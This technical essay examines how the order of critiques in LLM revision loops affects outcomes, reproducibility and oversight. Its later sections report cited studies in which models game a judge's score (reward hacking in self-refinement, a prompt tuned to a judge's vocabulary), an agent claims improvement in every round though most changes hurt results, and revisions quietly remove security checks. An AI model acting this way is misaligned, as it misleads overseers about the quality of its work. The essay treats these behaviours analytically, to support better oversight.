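Suppose a developer uses these pairs to train a reward model that simply adds up features:

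r = w₁a + w₂b

where a is 1 if the draft has change 1 and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for change 2. The pair from the first loop makes w₁ positive and the pair from the second makes w₂ positive. Draft 11 then gets w₁ + w₂, the highest score of all, although it is worse than either 10 or 01.

To put numbers on this, assume that each weight matches the true gain in its pair and that a weight stays at zero if no pair bears on it:

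| Draft | True score | Trained on change 1 first | Trained on change 2 first | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 01 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With data from a single order, 11, the report with both openings, ties for the top score. Adding data from the other order corrects the scores of 10 and 01 but increases the error for 11, which then ranks clearly first. A language model trained to maximise this reward would learn to put both openings in every report.

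The developer needs a pair that includes 11. The pair "01 better than 10", which compares two revisions of the same draft, makes w₂ larger than w₁ but leaves 11 ranked highest. A loop that rejects bad changes will already have produced a pair with 11, because it adds the second change and reverts it when the score falls. Keeping the rejected draft gives "10 better than 11" in one order and "01 better than 11" in the other.

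The additive model can't fit all of these pairs, because "01 better than 00" requires w₂ to be positive and "10 better than 11" requires it to be negative. If it is trained equally on the two original pairs and the two new ones with the usual logistic loss, the loss is lowest when both weights are zero, which gives every draft the same score. The model needs a third term, w₁₂ab, for the interaction between the changes. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and w₁₂ = −4, it reproduces all four true scores.

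This is a derivation, not an experimental result. Real reward models are neural networks, which can represent such interactions. But if the training pairs never include a draft with both changes, the score of such a draft depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### Dividing credit between critiques

Some loops apply every critique even if the score falls. Both orders of the report then end at draft 11, with a score of 1, but the critiques seem to contribute different amounts:

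| Order | Contribution of critique 1 | Contribution of critique 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique 1, then critique 2 | +2 | −1 |
| Critique 2, then critique 1 | −2 | +3 |
| Average | 0 | +1 |

The averages are the critiques' *Shapley values*, a measure from the theory of cooperative games. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses it to divide credit among models that work together, derives the general formula. If v(S) is the score after applying the critiques in the set S, the value of critique i is

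φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other critiques, and n is the total number of critiques. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the critiques in S come before i. The values always add up to the total gain, which here is 0 + 1 = 1.

Critique 1 can be useful even with a value of zero, because it still improves the report by two points if critique 2 never arrives. Its value also depends on the other critiques in the set. Adding the summary box from the earlier example as a third critique changes the values to about 0.83, 1.83 and 4.33, so critique 1 now has a positive value for the same request. *SAVOIR* (2026), which applies Shapley values to remarks in a dialogue, treats a low or negative value as a sign that a remark may be redundant or harmful, but this interpretation holds only for the particular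 set of remarks.

The formula assumes that each set of critiques has one score, whatever order they came in. *SCAR* (2025) meets this condition when it divides a reward among parts of a text, because it always puts the chosen parts back in their original order before scoring them. The assumption fails when revisions do not commute. Suppose the medicine notice scores one point for including the caveat and one for staying within 100 words. If the caveat comes first and survives the cut, each critique adds a point, and the final score is 2. If the cut comes first, it adds a point, but the caveat then adds nothing because it puts the notice back over 100 words, so the final score is 1. The average credits are 0.5 for the caveat and 1 for the cut, which add up to 1.5 and match neither final score.

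### What random order can and cannot fix

Drawing a new random order for each draft, as Bai and colleagues did with their principles, prevents the same critique from always benefiting from going first. If the report loop always tries change 1 first and rejects bad changes, every final draft is 10 and the training data contain no example of 01. With random orders, about half the final drafts are 10 and half are 01. Averaging a critique's contribution over random orders also gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value without trying all 3.6 million orders of ten critiques, provided that each set of critiques has a single score. Shuffling once and using that order for the whole dataset has neither benefit.

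When one order is known to be better, randomising the order gives up some quality in return for variety. With random order, the reports score 2.5 on average, whereas always trying change 2 first would give 3. In the medicine notice, adding the caveat last always breaks the word limit, so random order puts that fault into about half the training examples.

The variety can also mislead a model that learns each feature separately. Each opening appears in half of the reports, but the two never appear together. If the model learns how often each opening appears but does not learn that they exclude each other, it writes all four drafts equally often and averages only 1.5. A strong language model would probably learn the pattern.

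Another remedy is to run both orders on the same initial draft and keep the better result. This gives a score of 3 every time and supplies the pair "01 better than 10". It requires a reliable score and twice as many revisions, and the number of possible orders grows quickly as critiques are added. Like the other calculations here, the score of 3 follows from the invented scores and has not been tested in an experiment.

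### The order of finished examples

Once the drafts are final, the developer still has to choose the order in which the model trains on them. This order has a separate effect from revision order because it changes only the sequence of the texts. Shuffling finished notices can't restore a caveat that a revision removed, and randomising the order of critiques doesn't determine which notice the model trains on first.

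The order of training examples can matter a great deal when there are few of them. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to translate from English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino with 100 to 500 examples. The order of the examples accounted for more of the variation in test scores than the choice of examples did.

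Order can also matter with large datasets. In their olympiad project, Li and colleagues sorted about 338,000 worked solutions by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected each text was to the model before training. Each pass through the data went from the most unexpected solutions to the most familiar. They report that this order helped the model keep its existing abilities while it learned a more rigorous style of proof. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a narrower effect in pretraining. One ordering based on word frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on a grammar test of phrases such as "at most", but most other grammatical abilities changed little.

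In one theoretical case, the order of preference training makes no difference. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, train on one source of preference pairs at a time, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. They prove that if every stage reaches its exact and unique optimum, each source adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of each response, apart from a constant shared by all responses to the same request. These amounts have the same sum in any order, so the final model is the same.

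Because real training stops short of the exact optimum, Tamine and colleagues tested three sequences for groups of three, six and nine sources, with four families of models. They measured how much more probable each model made the better response than the worse one, and compared these gaps between models. The differences between sequences were at most twice the average difference between repeated runs of one sequence. An effect of that size could still be real, but it is similar in scale to the variation between runs.

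Sequential training can also leave a trace in a model's activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on six datasets in turn. A simple classifier using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B could tell material in the first dataset from material in the last with about 85% accuracy. When the model was trained on a mixture of all six from the start, the classifier did no better than chance.

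## Reproducing a revision loop and measuring its order effects

Tamine and colleagues compared the differences between their training sequences with the differences between repeated runs of one sequence. Experiments on the order of critiques need the same baseline.

### What a repeat can reproduce

A second run may reproduce the exact text of the final draft. A second set of runs may instead reproduce the distribution of outcomes. For example, the caveat in the medicine notice may again survive in about 60% of runs, even though the notices are worded differently. A new study may get different numbers but reach the same conclusion, such as that the caveat should come before the cut.

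A system's overall score can be stable even when its individual runs vary. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a question-answering system built on GPT-4o mini, all at temperature 0. The runs were not identical, but the best and worst differed by only 13 correct answers out of 1,540.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used language models to reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies. It assessed separately whether the new effect size fell within a set distance of the original and whether the new analysis supported the same conclusion. Similarly, when a revision loop is repeated, the gap between two orders could shrink from 10 points to 4 and still favour the same order.

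Researchers differ in which of these they mean by "reproducible." Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use it for similar findings from the same model on new data. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), it means consistent answers to reworded versions of a question. On 13 of 15 questions, GPT-5 was slightly more consistent across rewordings than across repeats of one wording. Someone who had tested only the rewordings might have blamed the wording for variation that occurs anyway. Similarly, someone who runs each order only once might blame the order for ordinary variation between runs.

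### Why temperature 0 does not fix the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and at temperature 0 it picks the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but Atil and colleagues found that it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the problem to the way servers handle several requests at once.

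Computers round the intermediate results of long sums, so the total can depend on how the terms are grouped. Starting from 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from different users together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines may group sums differently when the batch size changes. One user's logits can therefore depend on how busy the server is. An identical batch would give identical results, but users can't control which other requests are included.

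The company sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the company used routines that group sums the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

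Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that repeated runs of a prompt can produce different texts even when the prompt has a batch to itself. Disabling one attention routine made the runs identical. In one comparison, a token's logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which put another token ahead and changed the rest of the text. When Qi and colleagues varied the other requests in ordinary batches, pairs of runs gave the same text only 52.59% of the time. Changing the batch can affect actions much less. In a test where a model had to call software functions, it altered the call for 2 of 188 requests.

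A "deterministic" setting may not cover every case either. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such settings in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's setting gave identical logits in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B and one of the two attention routines tested, 193 of 296 comparisons matched when the batch changed, and none of 90 matched when the server split the prompt into different chunks.

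Reusing stored calculations from an earlier request also changed some of Gemma's logits. The same could happen in revision loops that keep their history, because each prompt repeats most of the previous one and the server may reuse the stored calculations. A changed logit affects the text only if it changes which token the model picks. Qin and colleagues' own system produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

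Exact repetition is also getting faster. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that keeps the size of the calculations constant instead of rewriting the routines. The method processes 15–324% more text in the same time than routines that work identically for every batch size. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates text quickly, checks it, and redoes any part that fails.

These methods require control of the server, and customers of a hosted model may not even be able to set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5 may reject requests that set the temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing patient details from medical notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting on Amazon's service. Fixing the random seed is no substitute, because a seed controls the random draws but not the arithmetic that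 produces the probabilities (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

### How differences build up and disappear

Suppose that two runs have matched so far, and that each round has a 10% chance of making their drafts differ. The chance that they match through all eight rounds is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so they part at least once with probability 0.57. The table shows the same calculation for other rates:

| Chance of parting per round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
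|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% |
| 47% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

The last row uses the rate at which Qi and colleagues' runs disagreed in ordinary batches. A reviser that copies most of a draft probably has fewer close choices between tokens than a model writing freely, so its runs may disagree less often.

Runs that part can also meet again. If drafts that differ have a 30% chance of becoming identical in each round, the share of pairs that differ after t rounds is

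D(t) = d / (d + r) · [1 − (1 − d − r)^t]

where d = 0.1 is the chance of parting and r = 0.3 is the chance of rejoining. After eight rounds, 25% of pairs differ, although 57% have differed at some point. Comparing only the final drafts would miss more than half of the pairs that parted.

For r to be above zero, the reviser must sometimes turn different drafts into the same text, and reaching a fixed point is not enough. The formula also assumes that once two runs have the same draft, they behave alike from then on. If the loop keeps its history, two runs can reach the same draft with different dialogue in their prompts, which makes them more likely to diverge again.

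### A test with two orders

An experimenter can test for an order effect in five steps:

1. Save one initial draft and one set of critiques, and use these exact texts in every run.
2. Assign each run to an order at random, so that runs of different orders alternate unpredictably over time.
3. Run every order many times with the same model, settings, history rule and number of rounds.
4. Score the final drafts without telling the judge which order produced them.
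5. Compare the differences between orders with the differences between runs of the same order.

Ning, Li and Yu (2026) took similar precautions in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, a study of one model revising another's work. They saved the first model's answers and reused them throughout, and in their main comparison they changed only the draft in an otherwise identical prompt.

Interleaving runs of the different orders protects against mistaking changes in a hosted model for order effects. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) warns that such drift is systematic, even though it looks like noise in a single snapshot. If every run of one order took place on Monday and every run of the other on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night could look like an order effect.

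Suppose order A succeeds in 70 of 100 runs and order B in 60. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.067

or 6.7 points. The 10-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23 points. Even if the true rates are exactly 70% and 60%, an experiment of this size will find a significant difference only about a third of the time. To find one 80% of the time, each order needs about

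(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 350 runs

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a difference between 65% and 60% would take nearly 1,500 runs per order.

All these runs start from one draft, so the result may not hold for others. The alternative is to run each of many initial drafts in both orders. McNemar's test, which Ning and colleagues use, compares how many drafts succeed only in order A with how many succeed only in order B. If 15% succeed only in A and 5% only in B, the gap is still 10 points, but about 155 drafts are enough to detect it. Comparing each draft with itself removes much of the variation in difficulty.

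McNemar's test finds nothing if the two groups are equally large, even when order decides the outcome for many individual drafts. Running each order twice on every draft can reveal such an effect. For a given draft, let p be the chance of success in order A and q the chance in order B. Two independent runs of A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of B with probability 2q(1 − q), and a run of A disagrees with a run of B with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

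(p − q)²

Suppose two runs with the same order disagree on 10% of drafts, and two runs with different orders disagree on 30%. If p and q are a draft's probabilities of success under the two orders, the average of (p − q)² is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The typical gap between p and q is the square root of that, about 45 percentage points, even if both orders have the same overall success rate.

### More orders than anyone can try

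Ten critiques have 3,628,800 possible orders, so an experimenter has to sample them. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) divides the variation in multilingual test results into variation between languages and variation between repeated runs. The same approach works for orders. If each sampled order has m runs, then

variance of the order averages = σ²_order + σ²_run / m

where σ_order is the spread of the true averages of different orders and σ_run is the spread of individual runs within an order.

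Suppose an experimenter runs 20 random orders 25 times each and scores the final drafts out of 100. If runs of the same order have a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone would give the order averages a standard deviation of 10/√25 = 2 points. If the averages instead have a standard deviation of 2.5, the estimate of σ²_order is 2.5² − 2² = 2.25, which gives an estimated standard deviation between orders of 1.5 points. The F statistic is 2.5²/2² = 1.56, just below the 5% threshold of about 1.61. After 500 runs, the experimenter still could not be sure that order has an effect, but could conclude that any effect is small compared with run-to-run variation.

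If the scores are far from normally distributed, the experimenter can shuffle the order labels among the final drafts a few thousand times and count how often the shuffled averages are spread at least as widely as the real ones.

Repeating each order matters because ordinary variation can be large. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between outputs from the same model and prompt made up between 10.56% and 33.70% of the total variance, depending on the measure. But repeating a few orders many times doesn't help much in estimating how the other orders differ. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this problem using simulated ratings. Every combination of prompt and model gave consistent ratings over five runs, but the models disagreed about which responses were better. With only three models, the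 estimated variance in how harshly they rated was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Running three orders a thousand times each would estimate how much the other 3.6 million orders differ just as imprecisely.

A sample may also miss rare bad orders. Twenty random orders have a 64% chance of including at least one of the worst 5%, and fifty have a 92% chance.

Sampling is more efficient for testing whether one particular critique should come before another. If each of 700 runs uses a new random order, the caveat comes before the cut in about 350 of them and after it in the rest, and the same runs can be used to compare all 45 pairs of critiques. At the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to matter by chance, so a stricter threshold of about 0.1% per pair is safer. Running each order and its reverse balances every pair exactly. However, this design can't estimate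 σ_order unless some orders are repeated.

More runs reduce only some kinds of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random variation, which averages out, from the effects of choosing a particular model, temperature or scoring method, which do not. A researcher who uses one reviser and one judge therefore can't tell whether another reviser would show the same order effect, even after a thousand more runs.

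### Critiques that no longer fit the draft

A critique that suits the initial draft may no longer make sense two rounds later. Suppose one critique of the medicine notice is "shorten the second sentence", but an earlier revision has merged that sentence with the first. The reviser might shorten whichever sentence now comes second, even though the critique was about a different one. Part of the measured order effect would then come from the critique's wording.

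Critiques that state a requirement, such as "explain the dose in no more than 12 words", are more likely to still apply after the draft changes than those that point to a location. The experimenter can also let the reviser skip a critique that no longer applies and record when this happens. Dropping those runs would bias the comparison, because the order affects how often critiques stop applying. If critiques stopped applying in 40 of 100 runs of one order and 5 of 100 of the other, the remaining runs would no longer be comparable.

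The alternative is to have the critic write a new critique of each draft. This is closer to how most loops work and avoids outdated requests. But the experiment then measures path dependence rather than an order effect, because the experimenter can choose which critic goes first but cannot assign a complete order of critiques. If the critic samples its output, results also vary more between runs, so the experiment needs more of them.

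*RefineBench* falls between the two because its checklists are fixed in advance, with an average of 9.9 items per problem, but the feedback in each round lists only the items that the current draft fails. If a later revision undoes a fix, the feedback requests it again. Running the same starting drafts with both fixed and updated feedback would show how much of an order effect remains when the critic can respond to it. If the gap between two orders were 10 points with fixed feedback and 3 with updated feedback, updating would have removed most of the effect.

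The task also has to be hard enough that the model still fails some items after revising. With feedback on every failed item, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% on *RefineBench* by the fifth turn. If two feedback orders both end near 98%, their scores can't differ much, even if the drafts are very different.

A strong reviser can also mask an order effect by ignoring the draft and solving the problem again. Ning and colleagues tested for this by replacing the draft with an empty one in the same format. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o mini answered 33.3% correctly. A Gemini Flash model that reviewed those answers scored 87.4%, but it scored 90.4% with an empty draft and 89.9% with no draft, so the improvement didn't depend on GPT-4o mini's answers. In competitive programming, the reviser did worse with the weaker model's drafts than with empty ones, so there it did use the drafts.

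An order experiment can include the same control by giving the reviser an empty draft in the last round. If the scores stay the same, the last revision makes little use of earlier work, and a small order effect in that loop would not be evidence about loops where the reviser edits the draft it receives.

### What a report should record

Other researchers can repeat or reinterpret an order experiment only if they know the details of the loop. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend publishing code, prompts, codebooks, training data and trained models. A study of revision order needs several further items:

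| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full text of the initial drafts and critiques | A shorter or reworded critique can change the result by itself |
| The orders, how the experimenter chose them, and the runs of each | Readers need both to separate order effects from run-to-run variation |
| Exact model version and dates of the runs | The provider may change or withdraw the model |
| Temperature, seed and reasoning effort, including defaults | The same model with other settings is a different reviser |
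| The history the reviser received in each round | Old dialogue can change the next revision of an identical draft |
| Server software, batch settings and hardware, if known | They can change the text even at temperature 0 |
| Stopping rule and rule for choosing the final draft | An early stop can turn a temporary difference into a final one |
| Judge, scoring instructions and what the judge could see | A judge that knows the order may favour it |
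| All drafts, including those from failed runs | Others can apply a different measure of sameness |

Such details matter. The success of Yen and colleagues' loops depended on whether the critic could see the rubric and whether the prompt kept earlier attempts in full. Hardware belongs on the list because changing the number or version of the processors can change a model's answers even when it always picks the most probable token (Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

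Default settings can change between models without any error message. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model runs at medium reasoning effort when a request doesn't specify a level, whereas Claude Opus 5 ran at high. If an experimenter left the effort unspecified and changed only the model name from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the reviser's reasoning effort would also drop.

The experimenter's log may also differ from the history the model received. When a conversation moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to most other models, Anthropic's system removes the earlier model's stored reasoning from the prompt before the new model receives it, and the request still succeeds. In a loop that alternates between two revisers, one could therefore receive less of the history than the other.

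Researchers can't rerun a revision loop on a withdrawn model, even with a complete record of the original run. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Pugachev's experiments on simultaneous editing, to be retired from its own service on 30 November 2026. Anyone who wants to check those results must now use another model or work from whatever drafts Pugachev saved. With a downloadable model, researchers can keep the weights and server software and run the loop again years later.

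## What path dependence means for oversight

Few people will read the full record of a revision loop. Whoever approves a document usually sees only the final draft, and may think its history doesn't matter. The argument for checking only the final draft has three premises:

- The checks cover everything that matters.
- The final draft shows every relevant fault.
- Approval of one run is evidence that the next run will also be acceptable.

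### When a final check is enough

The argument can be entirely correct for a single output. Suppose that whether a draft is acceptable depends only on its text, and that a check passes every acceptable draft and no others. Learning the order of the critiques then can't change the verdict on a draft that has passed. Jiang and colleagues' checker works this way for word counts and required phrases, because the number of revisions a text went through doesn't affect whether it meets those requirements.

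The order of critiques starts to matter when the check makes mistakes. Suppose a check passes every good draft and 10% of the bad ones. If one order of critiques produces bad drafts 10% of the time, about 1% of the drafts that pass are bad. If another order produces them 40% of the time, about 6% of the drafts that pass are bad. Approval from the same check is therefore weaker evidence that a draft is good after the second order.

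This calculation assumes that the check misses the same share of bad drafts in both cases. A loop that revises towards the check may fix only the faults the check detects, so the remaining faults are harder to find.

### Flaws that the checks do not cover

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed both expert review and static analysis, which scans code for known kinds of flaw. GPT-4o rewrote each one ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human review between rounds. The researchers then examined all 400 results with scanners and by hand, and found 387 distinct vulnerabilities:

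| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code more secure | 38 | 7 |
| Make the code better | 67 | 14 |

The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the earliest rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. Shukla and colleagues also report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but do not give the counts behind that figure. Even when the instruction was to improve security, only 27% of rounds produced a net improvement, and most of those were among the first three.

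In one case, GPT-4o simplified a database query and removed the protection against malicious input. Such code can still return the right results, so it would pass a final test of the program's output. The experiment shows flaws accumulating over successive revisions, but it does not measure an order effect, because each sequence repeated one kind of request. It also used only one model, from 2024.

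In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran similar ten-round sequences. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 sequences ended with more flaws than they started with. For three other models, they counted only serious flaws found by a scanner, and these increased in 10.5% of sequences with GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. But in Claude Opus 4.5's review of the same code, reliability problems such as resource leaks had increased in 42.5% to 52.5% of sequences. The code would have looked much safer from the scanner's figures alone than it did from the review.

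Research reports can also improve on one measure while failing on another. In their study of report-writing agents, Chen and colleagues asked Perplexity's agent to reflect on its reports and revise them. The reports' presentation scores rose by 2.5 to 6 points, but 68% of the revised reports contained no citations.

### Faults that do not appear in the draft

Omissions are hard to see in a final draft. In one of Chen, Bian and colleagues' examples, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated user input. The scanners flagged nothing in the remaining code. A reviewer could notice the deletion by comparing the final version with the original program, but without the original they would have to know that the function should be there.

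Other faults appear only when people use the draft. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a sign-up page over six rounds to increase sign-ups, which a simulator calculated from features such as page size and the number of steps. They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change, with three runs of each:

| Basis for keeping a change | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
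|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim of improvement | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's judgement | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| An increase in measured sign-ups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of its changes did not increase sign-ups. The stronger model read the page, the changes and its own past verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. The third method always ends at its highest point because it discards every change that reduces sign-ups.

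In a second task, the page had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by looking at it, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge accepted no unhelpful changes on this task. This is a small pilot with simulated users, but it suggests that reading a draft is enough when the draft itself shows whether it meets the goal. Measuring outcomes can also miss problems. Removing the email verification step counted as an improvement because it raised sign-ups, but the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts.

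### What one approval says about the next run

Suppose that a loop has passed n independent test runs without a failure. The highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If reviewers approve the result of every independent run, the 95% upper confidence bound on the loop's failure rate is 95% after one run, 26% after ten and 5% after 59. A single approval therefore gives very little information about how often the loop fails.

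The limit on the failure rate also applies only to runs made in the same way. Ten successful notices from the caveat-then-cut order are no evidence about the opposite order, which always produces notices over the word limit. If testers draw a new random order for each run, the limit applies to the average failure rate over all orders, but they could still miss a rare order that always fails.

A flawed revision affects the most outputs when the draft is itself a prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a misleading explanation may affect one answer, whereas a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects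 did not change. Anyone could read the new prompt, but that would not reliably show how a model would behave with it.

### Who sets the order of critiques

Someone who controls the order of critiques can influence a draft without writing any of them. For example, putting "cut to 100 words" last can lead the reviser to remove a caveat, even though nobody asked for that. Each request looks reasonable, so someone reading the list of critiques would not see the influence.

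Political scientists have studied a related power, which is control over the order in which a group votes on alternatives. Suppose two properties, such as formality and technical detail, give every draft a position on a plane. Three reviewers each prefer drafts closer to their own ideal, which is (0, 0) for A, (6, 0) for B and (0, 6) for C. Starting from a draft at (2, 2), an agenda setter proposes three replacements in turn, and the majority decides each time:

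| Draft | Distance from A's ideal | Distance from B's ideal | Distance from C's ideal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.47 | 4.47 | |
| (3.9, 3.9) | 5.52 | 4.43 | 4.43 | B and C |
| (3.9, −3.8) | 5.45 | 4.34 | 10.55 | A and B |
| (−3.8, −3.8) | 5.37 | 10.51 | 10.51 | A and C |

Every replacement wins by two votes to one, yet all three reviewers prefer the first draft to the last.

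*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proved that this power is general. If voters judge alternatives by distance from their ideals in two or more dimensions, and every alternative loses to some other, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. In one dimension, the median voter's ideal never loses, but in two or more, an unbeatable alternative exists only when the voters' ideals have a rare kind of symmetry.

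McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any two points under weaker assumptions. It requires only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The extended result also covers end points that every voter likes less than some alternative, such as the last draft in the table.

In practice, agenda setters may have less control. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving a group towards the centre of the space is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas probably end near the centre. Shepsle considers voting on one dimension at a time in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979). For the three reviewers above, the median ideal is 0 on both dimensions, so the group reaches (0, 0) whichever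 dimension it votes on first. This removes the effect of order, but the outcome is exactly A's ideal.

The analogy with revision is limited. McKelvey's agenda setter can introduce any alternative, while someone who arranges five fixed critiques has only 120 orders to choose from. A reviser usually carries out a request without a vote, and nobody can plan the result exactly because the output is sampled. A loop that accepts a revision only when it raises one fixed score can't finish below its starting score, whatever the order of the critiques.

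The theorem therefore doesn't imply that reordering critiques can produce any draft. It applies better when one person writes a new critique after each draft and a panel approves each change by majority. Such a panel can protect itself by voting between the final draft and the initial one, since in the table every member would vote for the initial draft.

### When the judge is part of the loop

When a model scores every draft, revision can also lead to *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration, using 23 college application essays. One model played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay out of 10 and gave advice, and the author rewrote it. Three people from a team of 23 also scored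 each version with the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same loop.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap between judge and human scores was smaller with GPT-4. A copy of the GPT-3.5 judge that read each essay without the dialogue gave scores close to the human ones, so using a model as judge doesn't by itself explain the inflated scores.

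Pan and colleagues then varied whether the author and judge saw one or three earlier rounds. A clear gap appeared when both saw the same number, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one role saw three rounds. They suggest that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays, however, the study could have missed a smaller gap.

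Later work isolates one part of that context, the score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a prior score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower ratings on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rating fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

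In a follow-up test, neither a warning to disregard the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the shift. The experiment shows that a judge's rating of an unchanged text can depend on information in the prompt about earlier rounds. Because all the earlier scores were low, it can't show whether high scores inflate later ratings, as they may have in Pan and colleagues' loops.

### Rechecking requirements and restoring drafts

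Rechecking every requirement after each round catches regressions before later revisions build on them. Regressions are common enough to justify this. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), functional correctness fell over several rounds of code refinement, by amounts ranging from 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano to 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. But models don't always fix the faults that rechecking finds. Jiang and colleagues rechecked everything exactly in every round, and their 19 models still averaged only 55.5% success.

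The number of checks grows with the number of rounds, so checking 20 requirements in each of eight rounds takes 160 checks instead of 20. If each check wrongly fails a sound draft 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 80%, and every false alarm can prompt a revision that breaks something.

Rechecking also misses whatever is not on the list. Chen, Bian and colleagues tested a rule that rejected any change for which a scanner reported new flaws. With the rule, the scanner found that no sequence ended with more serious flaws, but a model reviewer found that hidden security problems had increased in 20.8% of sequences, compared with 12.5% without the rule. The researchers suggest that passing the scan encouraged riskier changes. If each figure comes from 96 sequences, as elsewhere in the study, the increase occurred in 20 sequences with the rule and 12 without it, a difference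 of about 1.6 standard errors. The rule may therefore not have made the code worse, but it clearly left many problems in place.

The full system also protects specific security functions from deletion and gives the model feedback on rejected changes. It reduced the rate of hidden problems to 2.1%, but task completion fell from 100% to 77.1%. A loop that rejects this many changes may leave important requests undone.

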